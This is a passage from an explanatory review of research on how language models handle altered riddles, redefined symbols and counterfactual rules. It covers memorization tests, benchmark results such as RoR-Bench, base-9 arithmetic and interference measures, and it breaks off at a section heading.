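To find out which riddles the models knew, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked them to continue it word for word. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the real ending it contained in the right order, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as almost word for word. All nine models could complete the well-known riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

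Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, but this could be because stronger models are better at both. Across individual riddles, however, for each increase of one standard deviation in how well a model recalled a riddle, its odds of success were 1.43 times as high on the genuine version and 0.76 times as high on the altered one. If the chance of success would otherwise be 50%, it would be about 59% for the genuine riddle and 43% for the altered one. General ability should have improved both, so the opposite effects suggest that models were recalling the original answers.

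A model that knows a riddle does not always repeat its original answer, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both recalled 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but their scores on the altered riddles differed by 51 points. Some other difference between the two models must determine whether they use what they remember, but the study was not designed to identify it.

#### Quick answers

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model ran with extended reasoning, which is the study's main limit. The researchers turned off Qwen3.5's thinking mode because its responses kept timing out, and ran the other models on their default settings. Any model whose default settings included hidden reasoning would have had an advantage. The request for a one-sentence explanation also left the models little room to work through the question in writing. The study therefore compares people who had as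 long as they liked with models that mostly had to answer at once. It doesn't measure how often the same models would give the original puzzle's answer if they were allowed to check it.

Reasoning models can also recite the answer to the familiar puzzle, as o1 did in the duck example, but the riddle study does not estimate how often the models of 2026 do this.

### Puzzles a model is known to have seen

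Researchers usually have to infer what was in a model's training data, and this gets harder once altered puzzles are also public. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), an early collection, contains slightly changed versions of famous riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, which a model is supposed to solve as stated. It has been online since May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A model trained later may have learned the altered versions as well, in which case a good score on them would show as little about reasoning as a good score on the originals.

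Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this uncertainty by training models on their own puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves," she must be a knave, because a knight could not say this. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight. If she says instead that at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses. A knave who said this would be telling the truth, so Anna must be a knight and Ben the knave.

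A computer program wrote puzzles with two to eight people, changed one statement or part of a statement in each, and worked out the new answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. To measure memorization, they counted the puzzles that a model solved in the original form but not after the change:

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved in both forms) ÷ all puzzles

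If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of them in both forms, its score is 0.5. The models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered accuracy more than changing its names or the order of its statements. The models had evidently learned something more flexible than the exact text, but they often still gave the old answer when the logic changed.

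In the one exception among the wording changes, the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associated knights with honesty and disregarded the new definition.

The models were also learning to reason. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles paired only with their answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes, which memorizing answers would not explain.

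Memorization and reasoning can increase together because the memorization score depends on how many puzzles the model solves. Suppose early in training a model solves 20% of the puzzles, then fails 90% of those after they are changed. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. If it later solves all the puzzles and fails only half after they are changed, its score rises to 0.5, even though its answers have become more robust. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern as they trained Llama 3 8B.

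So a model that recites an old answer may still be able to solve the puzzle. Malek and colleagues' results with rewritten puzzles also suggest this. The knights-and-knaves result is better controlled, because the researchers knew exactly which puzzles were in each model's fine-tuning data, but it comes from two fairly small models trained on the same puzzles several times. Large models are trained on famous riddles in many different wordings, which may have a different effect.

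### Edits that look like misprints

A model trained on the cowboy riddle might treat "Monday" as a misprint and answer the original version. The Princeton results can't show whether people would do the same, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew a riddle, and someone who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a misprint.

The Princeton prompt also gave models no good way to suggest that the edit was a mistake. It asked for one definitive answer, and a response that gave both the literal answer and the famous one would have been counted as wrong or left out. Fascendini and colleagues respond that even if looking for a trick is rational, the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. But noticing the edit and guessing that it is a mistake is a different problem from never noticing it, and a clear instruction should help only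 with the first.

*Recitation over Reasoning* introduces RoR-Bench, for which 17 people collected simple Chinese problems, mostly brain teasers and puzzles for children, and changed a key condition in each. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems with images. In one text problem, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, and the current flows at 3 km/h. In the original version, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours, so it covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and needs 12 hours to return at 12 km/h. In the altered version, it drifts downstream for 8 hours, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and can return in 2 hours, but o1 still answered 12 hours.

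The researchers tested the models again after telling them that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with the assurance | Altered, with the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
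| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |

Several of the best models lost more than 60 points on the altered text problems, and the average loss across all models was 52 points. These losses are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose originals that leading models could solve. When the models were assured that the problems contained no misprints, the average loss was still 47 points. This assurance raised o1's score by 11 points, so suspected misprints may explain some of its errors, but they explain few of DeepSeek-R1's.

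But the assurance lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems by 37 points, because the model interpreted them too literally. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the question didn't include a definition of fairness.

Including the original problem and its solution in the prompt also helped. With both this example and the assurance, o1's score on the altered problems rose to 49.4%. If the model had been blindly copying the most prominent solution, seeing the old one just before the question should have lowered its score. The comparison probably made the changed condition easier to notice.

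Expectations mattered most for the 32 altered text problems that have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. GPT-4.5 recognized only 13% of them as unsolvable at first, but 58% when given the assurance and one example of another unsolvable problem. Evidently it could detect many of the flaws but had treated the problems as solvable by default. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose only from 3% to 11%.

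GPT-4o, which graded the answers, also tended to criticize altered problems instead of the student's answers, so the researchers had to tell it not to question the answer key. This instruction gave the grader an assurance that the tested models did not receive in the main test.

Some wrong answers don't fit the idea that the model was correcting a misprint. o1 accepted the word "chicken" and invented a nickname to explain it, when it could have said that the word should read "duck". Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise accepted the boat's new 300 kg limit and used it in its calculation, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted it.

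Results on the 57 pairs with images also suggest how recitation starts. Many of the originals show famous optical illusions, and the altered versions change the picture or the question so that the usual explanation no longer applies. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 63.2% to 38.2%. The researchers noticed that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the illusion in their responses. Recognizing it helped on the originals, but probably also led the models to repeat facts about the illusion without checking the picture.

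### Edits that allow more than one answer

An edit can also leave a question with more than one reasonable answer. In one of Malek and colleagues' puzzles, a man in the dark has 21 blue, 15 black and 17 red socks. How many must he take to have one sock for each foot? The intended answer is two, but o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair. Malek and colleagues attribute this to o1 having memorised a different sock puzzle, but many people would also assume that the man wants his socks to match.

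The original version of this puzzle also has a wrong answer. It asks how many socks he must take to be certain of a black pair. The printed answer is 38, but the first 38 could be all the blue and red ones, so he needs 40.

*PHANTOM RECALL* has more questions of doubtful quality. It tests models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and reports near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Each puzzle has about six variants, so the results provide less independent evidence than 149 separate puzzles would.

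One variant concerns three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant chooses a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the intended answer is zero. The wording is contradictory, since an ant that must go clockwise has no direction to pick. One model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. This interpretation was sensible, but the answer counted as wrong.

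Another variant asks a condemned man to choose between a room full of raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions and claimed that three days without food would kill them or leave them harmless. This false claim is hard to explain except as a memory of the original. The intended answer is the first room, presumably because a fire in a fireplace is safe, but the room's description is so garbled that a careful reader might not choose it either.

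The researchers revised puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the model must choose whether it is more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald. The heat makes ice unlikely, so the bald dog is the better choice. However, an answer was marked correct only if it matched the intended one, even when an alternative was plausible.

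A stricter prompt raised the scores of five smaller open models by only 5 to 10 points. The best one, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The prompt included instructions not to use memorized solutions or assume a standard interpretation, and to check answers against the question. Because it changed several things at once, the improvement could have come from the checking as much as from the warning about memorized solutions.

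One RoR-Bench problem is ambiguous, at least in translation. Two cars leave cities 300 km apart, and the altered problem has them travel "in opposite directions", so they should never meet. That phrase can also describe cars driving towards each other, an ambiguity noted in GPT-4.5's output. In the Chinese wording, the cars drive away from each other. The researchers clarified the English version by specifying that the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west, but o1 still answered incorrectly.

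The Princeton study gives the best estimate of how much ambiguity matters, because people answered the same questions and the researchers scored their answers in two ways. Accepting other valid answers raised people's score on the altered riddles by only about 3 points, from 77.4% to 80.5%. A few of the riddles may still be unclear. One asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is December 25, although some people would say January. But people who hadn't heard the riddles answered about four out of five as intended, so unclear wording can't be the main reason that Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about one in three correctly.

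## Rules that contradict convention

Models also make mistakes when a question explicitly departs from convention. For example, the small models trained by Xie and colleagues made mistakes when knights lied and knaves told the truth in a puzzle. The models may have misunderstood the new rule, or understood it but reverted to the usual one. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have had to add other measurements.

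### Redefining π

The question about the first digit of π comes from Redefine, a set of 1,244 questions that Xudong Shen submitted to McKenzie and colleagues' contest. Each prompt contains a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word, followed by an easy question about it. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two fixed options, such as 4 and 3, rather than having it write out an answer. They counted the model as correct if it gave the higher probability to the option that fits the new meaning.

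McKenzie and colleagues tested several series of models, each covering a range of sizes. In every series, the smallest model scored above 50% and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored 50% or less, which is no better than guessing. These models included the two largest tested, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the usual meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt.

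The decline is real but hard to interpret, because scores near 50% could reflect confusion. The small models may also have scored well without understanding the redefinition. The digit 4 appears in the prompt about π and the digit 3 doesn't, so a model could beat chance by repeating nearby text. The contest also rewarded tasks on which larger models did worse, although the organizers guarded against flukes by testing each entry on private models that the entrants couldn't use.

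Two other winning tasks set an instruction against a memorized or expected phrase. In Memo Trap, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy", and the options are "heavy" and "fonder". GPT-4 scored below 50% on this task, lower than every GPT-3 model. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two model series that had extra training to follow instructions, although such training should have made the decline smaller.

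### The same task under a different rule

Most of the models in the contest were trained only to predict text, and none could work through a question before answering. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots that could. They built 11 tasks, each in two versions. The default version follows the usual conditions, and the counterfactual version changes one of them but keeps the general method the same.

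Addition in base 9 is an example of a rule that contradicts convention. A column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 35 + 47 is 83, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. In base 10 the answer is 82. A model that has learned a general method of addition should be able to add in both bases, while one that has mostly learned base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

The model would also do worse if it had missed the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question about each changed condition, which they call a counterfactual comprehension check. For base 9, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one. The number after 38 is 40, so a model that answers 39 is still counting in base 10.

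The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task and changed condition | Usual condition | Changed condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's output, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
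| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

GPT-4 passed at least 90% of the checks on each of these tasks but lost between 34 and 60 points on the tasks themselves. The contrast is starkest in chess, where GPT-4 correctly named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops every time but judged the legality of openings with only 53.6% accuracy. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so this result is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance.

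The check is only useful when a model passes it. An early version of Claude got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right, but it also failed more than half of the check's questions about the next number. Its low score on addition is therefore poor evidence that it knew the rule but failed to apply it.

Some of the changed tasks are also harder than the originals. In the card game SET, cards vary in colour, shape, shading and number, and three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all of them or different on all of them. Wu and colleagues reversed the rule for number, so that exactly two of the three cards must share it. They gave GPT-4 two cards and asked it to find the third among 12. Only one card can complete the set under the usual rule, but two different cards would fit under the changed one, because the number can take either of two values, so the player has more to look for.

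GPT-4 was more accurate at addition in the number bases that people use more often, and difficulty doesn't explain the differences. It got 74.0% of sums right in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, compared with 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 is the furthest of the four from base 10 and needs six extra digits, but programmers use it constantly. They also use base 8 fairly often, while hardly anyone uses base 9 or 11.

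With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. The gain in base 9 is at least as informative as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues stress, because the examples added nothing to the definition of base 9. Without the examples, GPT-4 apparently understood the rule but had no reliable method for applying it.

### Words used as symbols

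Later reasoning models can apply a table of new meanings in short problems. In *Semantic Deception* (de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), each prompt replaces the digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, lists what each one stands for, and then gives a simple addition problem. In one prompt, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so 34825 + 6071 becomes "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, and a model that answers "Paris" has read the words in their usual sense.

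The same five sums appeared with five kinds of symbols, from meaningless strings of letters to words that form a question. Each model attempted each version ten times, so every percentage in the table comes from 50 attempts.

| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
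| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The columns for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five rows. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two columns is unreliable. The figures for o1 and DeepSeek-V3 don't have this problem.

De Leeuw and colleagues recorded whether a model failed by answering the sentence instead of attempting the sum, or by getting the sum wrong. o1 failed three times, each time by answering the sentence. According to the table, GPT-4o never answered the sentence, but it added less accurately as the sentences became more meaningful. If those figures are right, the familiar meaning of words can disrupt a calculation even when the model has recognized that it should calculate.

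Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. Two of the five short questions end with "answer in one word", and one of the longer requests ends with "do nothing else". A model without built-in reasoning has to write its working in the answer, which these phrases may discourage. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may test something other than the handling of symbols. They still conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities, which is hard to reconcile with o1 getting 247 of its 250 sums right.

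The meanings of words can interfere even when the notation is ordinary. In *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE*, Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024) asked models to perform operations on two lists of words, such as finding the union (every word in either list) or the intersection (only the words in both). The words' meanings don't affect the answer. In one condition, each list contained words of a single kind, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other. In the "swapped" condition, the two lists exchanged half their words. A third condition used random words.

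| Operation | One kind of word per list | Random words | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 91.6% | 80.1% | 88.6% |
| Intersection | 91.1% | 86.7% | 50.1% |
| Difference (words only in the first list) | 95.9% | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| Symmetric difference (words in just one list) | 88.8% | 75.0% | 66.4% |

All these scores come from Claude Haiku, a small model from 2024, prompted to think step by step. Swapping lowered accuracy by far the most on intersections. One pair of swapped lists has "nan" and "grandpa" in the first and "gramps" and "granny" in the second. The lists have no word in common, so the intersection is empty, but a model that matched words by meaning would find several matches. Matching by meaning should cause fewer errors in unions, which include every word anyway, and Haiku's unions were more accurate with swapped lists than with random ones.

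The result for difference fits less well with the explanation that Haiku matched words by meaning. A model that confused "nan" with "granny" should wrongly leave "nan" out, but Haiku did just as well on swapped lists as on random ones. The contents of the wrong answers would show whether Haiku was matching by meaning.

### Instructions that go against training

Later training teaches conventions too, because developers reward answers that are correct, tidy and well formatted. A user may want the opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions that go against such conventions, half in English and half in Chinese. Some ask for ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks, or for code without comments. One asks for three sentences with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Another gives the model ten easy questions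 and requires it to get exactly five wrong.

Three of the eight types of instruction show how uneven the results are. The scores are for the English version.

| Model | All eight types | Counterfactual answers | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7% | 82.1% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 53.3% |
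| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 54.2% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 64.2% | 30.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3 235B (without thinking) | 40.3% | 51.9% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

The counterfactual questions, which come with explicit constraints, are the closest to redefining π. The best models of 2025 answered roughly four in five of them correctly.

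Flawed questions contain no rule to follow and test whether the model notices for itself that none of the options is right. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct total is 1520. Averaging such questions with the others makes the overall score hard to interpret. The thinking version of Qwen3, for instance, was much better than the non-thinking version at giving wrong answers on request but much worse at spotting flawed questions.

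When instructed to give wrong answers, the thinking version of Qwen3 complied 94.6% of the time in Chinese but only 58.4% of the time in English, even though the instructions are translations of each other. Its English failures therefore evidently don't come from a general inability to follow such instructions.

*Inverse IFEval* compares models' rankings on its unusual instructions with their rankings on IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary instructions. Qwen3 235B without thinking ranked fifth among the tested models on IFEval and fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. The new benchmark doesn't pair each instruction with a conventional version, so its scores can't show how much accuracy a model loses because an instruction is unusual.

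Small models still had trouble with false premises in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters that had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The larger model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of questions but 41.2% on questions whose premises contradicted known facts. The smaller model's scores were 64.2% and 36.0%. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so the contradictions may not explain the whole gap.

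### A Stroop test for word meanings

All these scores count a narrow success the same as a comfortable one. Wang's test measures the margin between the right answer and the conventional one. Like Stroop's colour-naming experiment, it compares a conflicting version with a neutral one. In the conflict prompt, a glossary redefines "doctor" as "forest", and the question asks for a word related to "doctor", for which the conventional answer is "hospital". The neutral prompt is identical except that it replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question with a word that has few associations.

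The two candidate answers are the same in both prompts. If "hospital" is simply a more common word than "forest", that affects both measurements and largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of asking about a word that already has a meaning:

interference = log-odds of "forest" over "hospital" in the neutral prompt − the same log-odds in the conflict prompt

Wang tested 11 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 176 redefinitions, each worded in four ways. Average interference was positive for every model and ranged from 1.3 to 2.7. The doctor example showed unusually strong interference, averaging 8.6 across six different neutral words in one small Gemma model. Individual results varied in direction, and about a fifth showed no loss.

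| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.2 |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | 2.5 |
| Another familiar sense | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.7 |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | 4.0 |

The same amount of interference does more harm when the model has only a small margin in favor of the right answer. If the log-odds of the right answer start at 8, interference that lowers them by 2 barely changes the chance of that answer, but if they start at 1, the chance drops from 73% to 27%. A model can therefore get every easy question about a redefined word right and still fail when something else in the question narrows its margin.

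Wang also tested whether stronger associations interfere more, as the competition explanation predicts. Wang used a separate prompt with no redefinition to measure how much each model ordinarily preferred "hospital" to "forest" as a word related to "doctor". After adjustment for word frequency, model size and several other factors, each extra unit of that preference came with about 0.11 more interference. If the definition had not weakened the old association, the figure should have been closer to 1, so the definition seems to have cancelled most, but not all, of the association. The relationship held for three kinds of redefinition, but for opposites it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

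Models with instruction training showed about 0.7 less interference than those without it. Resisting Correction found the opposite pattern, so instruction training has no consistent effect on how well models override a habit.

The method's main weakness is that it compares only two words. A careful reader of the glossary might well answer "tree", since a word related to "doctor" should now be related to "forest", but that answer does not affect the score. The score also measures a preference for the next few tokens after a short prompt, which may not carry over to a model that first reasons at length.

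### Restoring the lost preference

To find out what the familiar word changes inside a model, Wang used activation patching, the method Qu and Gomes used to locate the planning stage in word problems. Wang tested five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on redefinitions such as "small" meaning "big", where the conventional answer is "tiny". Wang copied internal values from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word where it reappears in the question.

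Recovery measures how much of the lost margin the copying restores:

recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) ÷ (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A recovery of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full restoration. Copying at all three places gave average recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. The best pair of places gave between 0.59 and 0.89, and was always the two positions of the defined word. Copying there is close to swapping the word itself, so a large recovery is unsurprising. The new meaning, "big", is the same word in both prompts, so the extra recovery from copying at its position shows that the model represented "big" differently depending on the word it was defining.

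In a further test, Wang kept the values for the defined word but replaced those for its new meaning with values from a different redefinition. Recovery fell in all 142 cases and averaged below zero in every model, so patching in the mismatched values was on average worse than not patching.

The raw scores of the two answers show why. Both the matching and the mismatched values lowered the score of "tiny", the conventional answer. The matching values mostly left the score of "big" nearly unchanged, but the mismatched ones lowered it much more than that of "tiny". For a model to follow a definition, the score of the conventional answer therefore has to fall while the new answer keeps its score.

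The test can't show exactly what that support consists of. The values from another redefinition usually belonged to a different new meaning, so they may have done harm only by inserting the wrong word. The experiment also tested only opposites, the one kind of redefinition for which the strength of the old association didn't predict interference.

### Naming the colour and ignoring the word

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Stroop's task and 12 others from psychology and tested 54 open models on them. Each Stroop trial presents a word and a colour label as text, and the model must name the colour and ignore the word. The models averaged 92.6% accuracy when the word and colour agreed, but 55.5% when they conflicted. In published data from 521 people who took the ordinary version, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

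On conflicting trials, the models named the word 37.6% of the time, which accounted for about five in six of their errors. People named it 4.2% of the time, which accounted for a little over half of theirs.

The effect of conflict varied widely between models. Across all 54, conflict raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than it did for people. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and only three of the nine were more affected by conflict than people were. These nine answered without extended reasoning, as did all but three of the 54 models.

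People and models took quite different tests, though. People saw coloured words and answered quickly. Much of conflict's effect on people is a delay, which the text version can't measure, and nobody gave people the text version. The results are therefore better evidence about differences between models than about whether any model is more distractible than a person.

Success on the easy trials, such as those where the word and the colour are both "red", also doesn't show that a model understood the task. A model that always reads the word would score 100% on them and 0% on the conflicting trials. An average of 55.5% could come from some models misreading the instruction and others following it every time, or from many models following it inconsistently.

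### Misunderstanding a rule or slipping

The most direct way to find out whether a model has understood the rule is to ask an easy question about it. A model that answers correctly but still fails harder questions may have slipped back to the usual rule, or it may lack a practised method for the new one. GPT-4 improved when given worked examples in base 9, which suggests that lack of practice was much of its problem. The table sets out what each problem should look like.

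| Fault | Easy question about the rule | Wrong answers | Same rule with an unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the rule | Usually wrong | Often the default answer | Little or no better |
| It lacks a method for applying the rule | Right | Varied mistakes | Little or no better |
| It slipped back to convention | Right | Mostly the default answer | Much better |

A model that is asked to add 35 and 47 in base 9, but adds in base 10 out of habit, will answer 82 instead of 83. If most of GPT-4's wrong sums were correct in base 10, this habit caused them. If the errors were scattered, with missed carries and miscounted columns, more practice would be the likelier remedy. Accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

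The last column corresponds to Wang's neutral prompt, which keeps the definition and removes the old meaning. The preference for the new answer was usually stronger with that prompt, so difficulty with definitions in general can't explain the loss. Redefine could add the same control by pairing "Redefine π as 462" with a prompt that defines an invented symbol as 462 and asks for its first digit. A model that fails on both prompts has trouble with the instruction or the format, while one that fails only on π is following the convention.

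Repeating a question also helps distinguish misunderstandings from slips, because a model that has misunderstood a rule should fail fairly consistently, while a slip should appear only some of the time. o1 answered the sentence instead of the sum in 3 of its 50 attempts at the most tempting level and added correctly in the other 47. Hou and colleagues took only one response per trial, at the setting that always picks the most likely token, so their data can't show how often a model would change its answer.

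Even a perfect score on the easy questions doesn't show that a model kept track of the rule while answering the main question. Wu and colleagues mostly asked the easy questions in separate prompts, so GPT-4 could apply base 9 correctly when asked for the next number and still lose track of it halfway through an addition. For a few tasks, they put both questions in the same prompt. This gives stronger evidence, because a model that states the rule correctly and then breaks it in the same response has clearly processed it.

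## Obvious cues that point to the wrong answer

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but they should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. The model has to infer this requirement because it isn't stated in the question, unlike the new rule in a question that redefines π.

The question spread in February 2026. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kévin, who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four told him to walk.

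Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, then asked 53 models the question. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose walking, usually because it saves fuel over such a short distance. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five answered correctly every time and 33 never did.

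Some correct answers were given for reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

Newer models do better, but single answers are unreliable. In Opper's June 2026 poll *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 correctly chose to drive, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3 chose to walk. In another Opper poll with the same wording, GPT-5.5 chose to walk. By July, all seven models in a third Opper poll chose to drive. If each model had only a 70% chance of being right, all seven would be right about 8% of the time. Claude Fable 5 answered a slightly reworded version correctly in Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* and called it a classic trick question.

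### Measuring the preference for walking

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights lean towards walking. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two possible answers:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive". If these are the only possible answers, a score of +2.2 means a 90% chance of "walk", and a score of −2.4 means an 8% chance.

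With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and the highest score corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favor of walking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in every phrasing and averaged −2.4. The other six models also did badly on questions about filling up at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tire. Across all three scenarios, they preferred driving in only 9 of 108 prompts.

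These scores measure the model's immediate preference, because it writes nothing before it answers. GPT-OSS-120B does much worse when it writes a response. It chose driving in only one of Opper's ten runs, and it answered 32% of questions of this type correctly in a broader test by Li and colleagues.

### Changing the distance

To find out how distance affects the answer, Li and colleagues asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking makes sense for a nearby coffee shop and driving for a distant one, but a car wash requires bringing the car at any distance. If that requirement determined the answer, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance.

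| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, first distance that favors driving | Car wash, first distance that favors driving | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
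| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

In every model, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The car wash curve was lower, so the models did respond to something about the car wash, but in six of them this effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance.

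GPT-OSS-120B follows the same pattern. It only weakly favors walking even when the coffee shop is 10 meters away (a score of +0.9, or a 71% chance of "walk"), so a modest shift makes it choose driving. On a test that asked only about the car wash, this model would have appeared to understand the requirement.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but in some models it varies with distance. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 meters but averages 4.9 over all distances. A high correlation between the curves doesn't rule out such variation, because two curves can be perfectly correlated even if one is half as steep as the other. The requirement may therefore also weaken the effect of distance. Even so, the requirement doesn't decide the answer in six models, because their car wash curves still cross zero.

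This supports the explanation that learned associations compete with what the question requires. If the models had only copied the usual answer about short trips, the two curves would have coincided. Similar tests with other cues are also consistent with this explanation. In one, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the customer needed, and its price varied from $0 to $500. Five of the six models tested chose the right shop at every price, but price still affected their scores.

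### Removing the distance or the goal

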